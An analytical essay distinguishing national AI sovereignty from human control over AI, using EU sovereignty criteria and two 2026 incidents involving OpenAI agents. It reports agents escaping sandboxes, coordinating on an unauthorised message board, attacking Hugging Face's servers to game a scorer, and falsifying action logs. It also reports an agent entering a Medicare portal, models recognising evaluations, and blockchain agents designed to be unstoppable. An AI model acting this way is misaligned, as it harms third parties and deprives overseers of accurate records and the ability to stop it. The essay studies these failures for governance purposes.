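# National control of AI and human control over AI, and why they are not the same

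## What do national control and human control of AI mean?

Control over artificial intelligence can mean the authority of a government or company to decide whether a system runs, on what terms, and who may read the data that passes through it. It can also mean that someone is able to make the system do what those in authority decided. A ministry can have full legal authority over a model that nobody, including its own engineers, can reliably correct. Another ministry might rent a model that its foreign maker can easily correct and stop, but have no say in those decisions.

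National control is a state's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without needing the consent of foreign companies or governments. Politicians usually call this AI sovereignty. Human control is people's ability to oversee, correct and stop an AI system. The nationality of the people in control matters only for national control.

Few organisations can build a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Most of these frontier developers are in the United States and China. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with those two but still want to influence how people build, use and govern AI. The debate about sovereignty is most active in these middle powers.

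### The layers of national control

Suppose a tax office answers citizens' questions with a chatbot. The chatbot depends on minerals, electricity, chips, a data centre, network cables, training data, a model, an application around the model, people with the skills to maintain all this, and a body of law. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, calls this the AI stack. It treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about the stack.

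National control has to be a spectrum, because no state owns every layer of AI. Tanner and colleagues rate the United States and China as leaders in nearly all the layers. Yet Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips but rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea to make them. The United States also buys critical minerals abroad, and China's AI industry relies on American semiconductor technology. Brookings lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC among its donors, and the conclusion that no country can do without foreign suppliers suits their interests. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings, and Chatham House also judges full self-sufficiency impossible, even for the two superpowers.

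Control of a single layer can also be split. Under a 2024 agreement, the Emirati company G42 owns data-centre infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, while Microsoft operates it and makes many of the decisions on compliance and security. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) lists several rival tests of whether a country has sovereign computing power: the territory a data centre stands on, the nationality of its owner, and the nationality of the chip supplier. The Emirates pass on territory and ownership but fail on chips. None of these tests covers day-to-day operation, which gives Microsoft its power over the infrastructure.

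Governments also differ in how much sovereignty they seek. Harder versions require a stack built entirely from domestic components, which most countries cannot afford. Softer versions require only some strategic control over foreign dependencies. Stanford HAI warns that the softer kind can create a false sense of security because vendors keep their leverage, but it arrives at a similar view, describing sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when necessary.

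Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, turn the idea of degree into an index:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Here *D*, *C*, *M* and *N* stand for a country's capacity in data, computing power, models and norms (how well systems fit local languages and values), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights *w* add up to 1 and reflect a government's priorities. Spending on any one item has diminishing returns. The models term also includes a bonus proportional to *D* times *C*, so a government that funds a national model while neglecting either data or computing power gains less from that spending.

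The index makes the trade-offs visible, but adding up scores seems wrong for at least one purpose, which is judging whether a country can keep its services running. That depends on the country's weakest layer. A country with excellent data but no secure supply of chips could score fairly well, and a foreign supplier could still halt its services. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on sovereignty and institutional learning, Tran (2026) criticizes single scores for a different reason, which is that they can let technical capability substitute for public accountability.

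Some definitions of sovereignty already include some human control. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and counts AI-safety frameworks among sovereignty's eight layers. By that definition, a country that cannot tell how its models behave lacks part of its sovereignty, even if it owns many data centres.

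### Why governments want it

Tanner and colleagues note that "sovereign AI" can become a means of protectionism, but they also call many of the aims behind it legitimate. Those aims deserve consideration on their own merits.

Continuity of service is the most obvious of them. A hospital that builds its work around a foreign model risks an access cut-off, in which the provider or the provider's government ends the hospital's use of the model while it keeps running for others. American export controls, tariff threats against allies and talk of military force over Greenland have made that risk harder to dismiss. Customers also cannot easily switch providers. Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider involves rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. A state may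 therefore have no workable way to change a public service's supplier, even when its jurisdiction over the service is undisputed.

National control also depends on who else can read the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. China requires companies that store data on its territory to let the state access it. Few governments would let an adversary's software run their power grid or emergency services.

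Domestic capability also gives a country bargaining power. The Emirates used cheap electricity and public wealth to secure the first foreign site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Other governments hope that an AI industry of their own will give them a say when international bodies write the rules. Governments also fear becoming mere customers while the valuable firms and jobs go elsewhere. This fear leads some to promote a national champion, a domestic AI company backed by the state for strategic reasons. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, expressed the general sentiment when he said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

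Some countries build their own models because the big developers serve their languages and cultures badly. Singapore put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a project for models in Southeast Asian languages. Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which developers must design around "core socialist" values. Such systems are sovereign models if the state or its firms can run them without a foreign provider. Switzerland's Apertus is also fully open. Developers who release open weights publish a model's parameters for download, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Nobody can recall the files afterwards, which protects users from being cut off but also means that no one can shut down every copy centrally.

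The strongest moral reason for national control concerns public services. If software helps decide who receives a benefit or which patient a doctor sees first, voters have a claim to authority over it. They can dismiss a minister but not the board of a foreign supplier. Tanner and colleagues accept that sovereignty strategies can restore democratic control over decisions that distant and unaccountable actors would otherwise make.

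These aims can conflict. Stanford HAI gives the example of a law that keeps data inside the country, which may give the regulator more power but also introduce security weaknesses. A government's promise of "more sovereignty" therefore means little until it specifies which aim it is pursuing and at which layer.

### What human control requires

People who control a system must be able to see what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, correct it, and stop it if correction fails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar list using cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires repeatedly sensing, deciding and intervening until the goal is met. This loop can fail because the indicators are late or misleading, because the people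 in charge cannot decide, or because they act at the wrong time.

A working loop can still be too weak to cope with its surroundings. Chin and colleagues call the capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, still have all their powers but may be unable to use them fast enough. The parts of an organisation must also work towards roughly the same ends, and its leaders must be able to change their goals when circumstances change.

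The first step of the loop, seeing what a model does, is difficult. Developers and governments rely on evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Britain set up its AI Security Institute for this work, and Singapore has a similar AI Safety Institute. But models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a model behaves differently when tested, its overseers get a false picture of it.

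Chin and colleagues argue that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a ministry that rents a chatbot has control at the level of the service because it can stop using the chatbot, but only someone with access to the servers can stop the model from running.

### How far control can slip

Loss of control, in its plain sense, means that an AI system acts outside human control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared published definitions for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement beyond this basic meaning.

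The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so the new wording more clearly covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this distinction between costly and impossible.

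The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* are a series of meetings of leading scientists from around the world. The Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton have signed several statements from these meetings. The 2025 Shanghai statement, which Stix and colleagues quote, also describes systems outside anyone's control. Its threshold is the size of the danger, "catastrophic and existential risks", and it includes no test of whether people could regain control.

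Both texts use the word "anyone", so if a ministry loses control of a model but a foreign company keeps it, no loss of control in this sense has occurred. Other definitions are less clear on this point. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for instance, refers to developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), refers to a human operator who can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes or return the system to a safe state. If a ministry operates a model that a foreign company developed, these two definitions can give opposite answers about whether the same event is a loss of control.

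To address this confusion, Stix and colleagues sort cases into degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase; it bought the goods without asking.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Staff eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
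- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The example is human extinction, after which nobody remains to regain anything.

The *Playbook* counts only the bounded and strict degrees as actual loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which on a literal reading would include Operator's shopping. Stix and colleagues think that reading is too broad, because the Code also requires a significant impact on the European market.

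The evidence behind their degrees of loss of control is fairly thin. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic damage for 12, of which eight fell in the bounded range and four ended in extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a US government risk assessment. They plot severity against persistence, but because they lacked better data, they use the same economic estimate for both, so the graph contains only one measurement. A system that nobody could switch off but that did little damage would have no natural place on it. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact, and the categories are useful as vocabulary.

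People can also lose control of AI without the system resisting them. Researchers call this passive loss of control when people come to depend on AI for important decisions until they can no longer do without it. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine oversight. A clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates on a small scale how dependence can develop. After three months of AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6%. Some writers link loss of control to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, but Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose considerable control to far less capable systems.

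### In whose interest

Even if we know that someone can control an AI system and who they are, we may not know whose interests they serve. Suppose a state owns a camera network outright, from the chips to the software, and the network identifies protesters exactly as the interior ministry ordered. National control is complete and human control has not failed, but neither makes the protesters any safer.

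Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance. Tanner and colleagues describe how the language of sovereignty can justify handing control points to state security agencies. The International Dialogues' 2024 Venice statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, names both malicious use and loss of human control as ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Human control alone does not prevent malicious use, because a malicious user needs a system that obeys.

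Democracies face a milder version of the problem. Tran cites research by Daniel Mügge, who found that the EU's debate on AI sovereignty has generally given more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens. Relying less on American platforms may strengthen European companies and ministries without giving workers or communities any more say. Tran's own test is whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to demand a response and correct it, and whether a workable alternative to the system still exists. A benefits office may have engineers who can fix a faulty model in an afternoon, but that does little for a wrongly flagged claimant if no one with authority has to hear the complaint.

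## Can a state own its AI and still lose control of it?

Yes, and the clearest case comes from the United States, which has more national control over AI than almost any other country. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, an American company, took part in an attack on another company's servers. (An agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) The United States needed no other country's permission to run or regulate those agents, yet OpenAI took nine days to realise that they were probably behind the attack. The federal government does not own OpenAI's models, but the failure did not depend on who owned them.

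People can also have firm control over AI that belongs to somebody abroad. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | People can oversee, correct and stop the system | People fail to do so |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not depend on foreign consent | A welfare agency sorts possible debts with software it runs itself, and trained staff decide each case | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (United States, July 2026) |
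| The state depends on a foreign company | Public servants try out OpenAI's tools and review the results (Australia) | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a Medicare portal (Australia, June 2026) |

The two examples of working human control are deliberately routine. Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments and the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has piloted a system that helps send simple debt cases to junior staff and complex ones to experienced staff. According to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, a trained person makes the final decision. If the agency runs the software itself, there is both national and human control. If it rents the software from an American firm, the example moves down a row, although the staff do the same work. The second example, a workshop described by IT Brief Australia, is already in the lower row. Public servants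 used AI with OpenAI's help to improve administrative tasks, and they could discard a bad result but had no say over whether OpenAI kept offering the tools.

Four examples show that every combination can occur, but not how often each one occurs or whether pursuing one kind of control weakens the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had no assignment there. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

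OpenAI meant to confine each agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without access to the open internet or contact with other agents. The agents got around both restrictions, as OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

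Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had accessed its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company's internal systems, which set off a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators linked that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion, and the company told the public the next day.

Yet there had been signs for almost two months. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it crashed. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet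 the next day.

In the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, OpenAI's sensing partly worked, but its decisions were poor. Some people at OpenAI had already seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating.

Once OpenAI understood the situation, it shut things down in stages. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models involved, though they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement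 learning run was still on hold. The company could therefore still stop its models once it knew it had to, though doing so caused what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

### What the independent investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three traced the attack to the agents' attempts to trick the program that scored them, after many were given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked. They wrongly expected a check that OpenAI's version of the program never ran, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

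Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that many had described the attack as outside their assignment but joined anyway. An early account in Fortune (2026) had said that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. A few refused on ethical grounds. This suggests that clearer instructions would not have been enough, since many agents had already stated the relevant limit in their reasoning.

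The agents also tampered with the records of their actions. In about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found entries that did not match what the agents had done. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. But human overseers rely on the same records, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing forgeries.

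OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed the questions in advance. These left out how well its safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The three investigators spent six days on its premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators admit that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Their main counts rest on a large body of raw data and seem solid, but we cannot tell from their report whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

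A state may also leave its control over AI developers unused. The United States can pass a law that gives investigators access to an American developer, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* reports on an investigation that took place because OpenAI invited the investigators. A LessWrong commenter responding to the paper asked for such investigators to get the same access as American air-crash investigators, through legislation if companies will not grant it.

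### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website while doing ordinary research on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

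The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for up to 54 of those days. It discovered the breach in August, by the 12th at the latest, while reviewing old evaluation and training runs. This was a failure of human control, because no one could correct the agent without knowing what it had done.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. Australia's weak national control mattered here because the government had no legal means of making a foreign company report sooner. The government itself was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email, sent on 10 September, went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety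 Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was at their discretion (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

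On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it. The government kept the review's findings private. Ministers went further in their own proposals. They want a safety regulator with the power to impose penalties, and they want every frontier developer operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation and disclose incidents quickly.

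The parliamentary committee's final report followed around the end of November. It made 46 recommendations, including that evaluators work inside the developers with "employee-like access". None of this had changed the law by 2 December, when the law firm Piper Alderman published *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach itself. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police gave parliament a narrower reason for not opening an investigation: nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent such conduct by an AI system.

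### Would an Australian model have prevented it?

Two days after Kwon's apology made the news, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported on a Senate hearing where local technology firms urged the government to build domestic AI capability from the ground up. There are good reasons to want that, but it would probably not have kept the agent out of the portal. Australia was involved because it owned a website that an overseas agent could reach, not because it was OpenAI's customer. The agent could have reached the site even if every Australian ministry had been using an Australian model.

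Suppose instead that the agent had been Australian. Its developer could have made the same mistakes, and Australian ownership would not have made anyone notice sooner. Ownership would have helped afterwards, because Australian authorities could have demanded the records, questioned the staff and ordered the developer to stop the model without relying on a foreign company's goodwill. A reporting law for foreign developers would secure some of the same benefits at much lower cost, if those developers want to stay in the Australian market.

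Domestic capability is easier to justify as a defence. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, a government needs reliable access to strong AI, and people who can use it, to find the holes in its own systems first. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* adds that domestic research capability would make the country a stronger partner when it negotiates access to foreign models. The most direct remedy for this breach was more routine than either of these. The portal was old and had a flaw, and Home Affairs has now ordered a government-wide search for similar weaknesses by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

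### How serious the two losses were

Both incidents were losses of control in the ordinary sense, because the agents did things that no person had asked for and nobody stopped them in time. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, and the Medicare breach counts as a deviation. The known harm was small, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access, so there was little left to contain.

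The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The reported damage looks far smaller than the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins, so by damage alone it was a deviation too. But a deviation should also be easy to contain, and here the agents returned within days of the first repair. OpenAI needed more than a week after the July alert to find and stop every version of the models involved. That difficulty puts the attack close to a bounded loss of control. Neither case was anywhere near strict loss of control.

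### The objection that these were testing errors

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it tells us much about far more capable systems. OpenAI had removed safeguards on purpose, the agents in the larger incident were taking a hacking test, and the company has since tightened its controls. In support of this view, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was assessing itself, and had already used hindsight to improve its monitors, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

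The word "contained" is more doubtful. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. Many of the agents had stopped when their runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI's own containment came a week later. The Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test, so the nature of the test cannot explain both incidents.

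The fact that the failures happened inside the company is also little reassurance. Developers run their newest models internally before anyone else sees them, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. In both cases, the agents reached other people's computers from inside the company.

It is uncertain whether far more capable models would respect limits more reliably or hide their actions better. METR has argued that a full investigation should ask whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported, but OpenAI's terms excluded that question. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last, though the "last" part is a guess. The incidents are strong evidence about how well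 a leading developer could monitor its own agents in mid-2026, but only weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Still, the harm was limited partly because the agents misread the scoring system and got in each other's way, and developers are working hard to make agents better at such things.

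## How do the two get confused, and is it always a mistake?

Within days of OpenAI's apology for the Medicare breach, Australian technology firms were urging the Senate to support domestic AI. The breach could have made their case more convincing to a listener for any of three reasons. The listener may not have noticed that "control" meant one thing in the news about the agent and another in the hearing. The listener may have believed that an Australian model would have kept the agent out. Or the listener may have known that it would not, but still thought dependence on American companies was the more serious problem.

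Of the three causes, only the belief about the model is a factual mistake. Using the same word for both kinds of control is harmless until someone draws a conclusion from it, and a country can have good reasons to worry about dependence first. But all three lead to the same speech in favour of national AI, so finding out which one is behind it takes some work.

### A shared vocabulary

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposed law meant partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign computing services. Its explanatory memorandum draws on a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, which the Commission summarises as calling for action aimed at "regaining and retaining control over data and cloud computing services". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used almost the same words about human control over AI, describing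 loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control".

Draghi was writing about control that non-EU companies have. Three of them hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Europe could in principle win back some of that control by changing suppliers. The safety experts were describing AI that nobody controls, which changing suppliers would not fix. Sometimes "control" refers to something broader than AI systems, as in the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, where leaders want to know how to "stay in control of their country's future".

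Other languages have this overlap too. German *Kontrollverlust*, literally "loss of control", can describe a machine that no longer responds or a government that can no longer control events. French *maîtrise* covers both command of a technology and keeping something in check. In Chinese policy, *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", is a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreigners, while officials also call for AI itself to be *kekong*, "controllable". A reader who sees only the word "controllable" in translation cannot tell whether the writer fears American export controls or a system that escapes its operators.

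The term "kill switch" usually describes a threat in debates about national control of AI, but a safeguard in debates about human control over it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 17 June 2026. According to the memo, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main worry abroad was that Washington had a "kill switch" over the use of AI. In discussions of AI safety, people hope to have a kill switch so they can shut down a system that misbehaves.

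The word "sovereign" is furthest from its usual meaning in some research on blockchains, where a sovereign agent is software that nobody can stop, including the person who launched it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains how this works. A blockchain keeps the same record on thousands of independent computers, so no single owner can erase it. Decentralised networks sell computing time by contract, which gives the agent access to a model. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, lets the agent create and store its own cryptographic keys where no person can read them, so the person who launched the agent can no longer inspect it or sign transactions in its place. People accept this because they hope the agent will earn money.

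Many parties keep such an agent going, including the model provider, the chip manufacturer and the computing network, but none can stop it alone. In a 2016 precedent, halting The DAO, a rogue blockchain program, required a disputed change to its entire network. By November 2026 the term had reached the general press, in Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026).

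A government that buys a sovereign model wants one that no foreigner can switch off. A sovereign agent is one that neither foreigners nor the government of the country where it runs can switch off, so it is under neither national nor human control. Using "sovereign" for both is unfortunate, but the shared word shows only that people could confuse the two. What governments ask suppliers to prove is better evidence of whether they expect sovereignty to make AI controllable.

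### What Europe's sovereignty criteria measure

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), published on 20 October, sets out the Commission's criteria for buying computing services for the EU's own institutions. The Commission used them to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

Each bid gets an assurance level from 0, where non-EU companies have exclusive control, to 4, "full digital sovereignty". The overall level is the lowest that the bid reaches on any of eight objectives, so a strong result on data cannot hide a weak supply chain. The Commission then ranks the bids that reach the required minimum by a weighted score:

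$$\text{Score} = \sum_{n=1}^{8} W_n \, \frac{s_n}{s_n^{\max}}$$

Here $s_n$ is the number of points a bid earns on objective *n*, $s_n^{\max}$ is the most it could earn, and $W_n$ is the weight of that objective. The eight objectives contain 39 published factors.

| Objective | Weight | Factors | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 6 | Who owns and finances the provider, and whether the service would survive pressure to end it |
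| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 5 | Which laws apply, and whether foreign authorities can demand access |
| Data and AI | 10% | 4 | Who holds the encryption keys, where the data stays, who can audit the use of AI models, and whether the models are under EU control |
| Operational | 15% | 6 | Whether Europeans can run the service and customers can leave it |
| Supply chain | 20% | 5 | Where the hardware and software come from |
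| Technology | 15% | 4 | Open standards and licences, documentation, and European computing capacity |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 5 | Certificates, monitoring, breach reports, security patches and audits |
| Environmental | 5% | 4 | Energy efficiency, reuse of hardware, disclosure and clean power |

Only two factors mention AI, both under "data and AI". One concerns the customer's ability to audit how AI models are used, and the other concerns the extent to which Europeans develop, train, host and govern them. No factor is about a model's behaviour, in the sense that a provider could fail it because of something the model does. An energy-efficient data centre can raise a bid's score, but no factor directly rewards having a model that obeys its operators.

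One possible way around this is a security factor that asks for compliance with named EU laws "and other EU frameworks", which an assessor could stretch to include the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The count also covers only the published factors. The tender turned them into 43 questions, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, and the Commission has elsewhere mentioned 48 criteria. Still, the guidance describes the higher levels for data and AI in terms of encryption, European design, logs and European auditors. The highest level requires logs that nobody can alter. Such logs would also help human overseers, since Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions. But the relevant factor is mainly about who has had access to data.

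One strategic factor could work against human control. In the 2025 version, a provider earned credit for being able to keep operating securely "against requests to cease or suspend the service". A hospital would want its provider to be able to do this if a foreign sanction prompted the request. But a developer would make the same request if it discovered its model attacking other people's servers. The later guidance narrows the factor to the ability to carry on when a vendor withdraws its support.

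The Cloud and AI Development Act, still a proposal in August according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), would give the whole public sector a common scale of four "Union assurance levels". Providers can certify themselves for level 1, while levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit. The European Commission's annexes list seven criteria for level 1 and eleven for each higher level, though many repeat from one level to the next. At level 1, a provider must be established in the EU and keep customers' data there unless the public body asks otherwise. Level 3 adds that staff must be EU citizens and, with some exceptions, that no foreign country or company may control the provider. At level 4, foreigners may not have effective control over the software components either. The criteria do not cover hardware. The two lower levels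 stay open to the big American cloud companies, and most public-sector demand is at those levels, according to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

None of the 40 criteria concerns a model's behaviour. AI appears in one rule, at levels 2, 3 and 4, which bans using data from the service to train an AI system that a foreign country or company operates. To check this, auditors may ask for a model card, a developer's description of a model. Safety researchers read model cards for test results and known dangers, but the auditor wants the model's name, version and sources of training and validation data, and a statement that data from the service stays in the EU.

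These rules for buying computing services are also relevant to AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes a Commission vice-president presenting the four levels as a way for providers of "cloud and artificial intelligence services" to demonstrate their sovereignty. The proposal also sets research goals for European AI. One is physical AI, such as robots and drones, that can move and handle objects "with minimal human supervision". These systems are also meant to operate safely, but independence from human supervisors is one aim of the programme.

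The EU deals with model behaviour elsewhere. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. The code refers to humans in general, so a developer gets no advantage under it for being French. The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself, has to ask the same question about models from Paris and San Francisco.

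So the Commission has kept the two kinds of control separate by covering them in different laws, which seems sensible. The mistake becomes likely later, when a ministry with a limited budget buys a service with a high sovereignty rating and assumes that somebody has checked the model. The wording of the label adds to the risk, since the top rating is for technology "under complete EU control". A buyer would have to read the criteria to learn that "EU control" refers to owners, laws and suppliers.

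### When national control depends on human control

Some work on sovereignty does address whether people can control the software. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres, optical networks and power systems involve more interacting variables than human operators can reliably manage in real time. It proposes giving part of the work to AI agents with strict limits. Each agent monitors conditions, checks its options against a written policy and proposes an action, but does not carry it out on its own authority. Together with digital twins (simulated copies of the infrastructure), these agents are meant to make a state's legal sovereignty work in practice.

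In this design, national control depends on human control. If the agents exceed their limits, the state loses control of infrastructure it owns outright. OpenAI also intended its agents to stay within limits. People could also lose control passively, even in a fully sovereign data centre. Operators who cannot follow the system in real time would have to judge an agent's proposals about it, and after a few thousand good proposals they may approve the next one without much thought.

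Human control depends less on national control than the other way around. A government's legal powers over a domestic developer can help after a failure, but they do little if government inspectors cannot interpret the records they obtain, or if an order to stop reaches only some copies of the system. The belief that sovereignty delivers human control is therefore wrong as a general rule, although sovereignty can provide useful access and legal authority.

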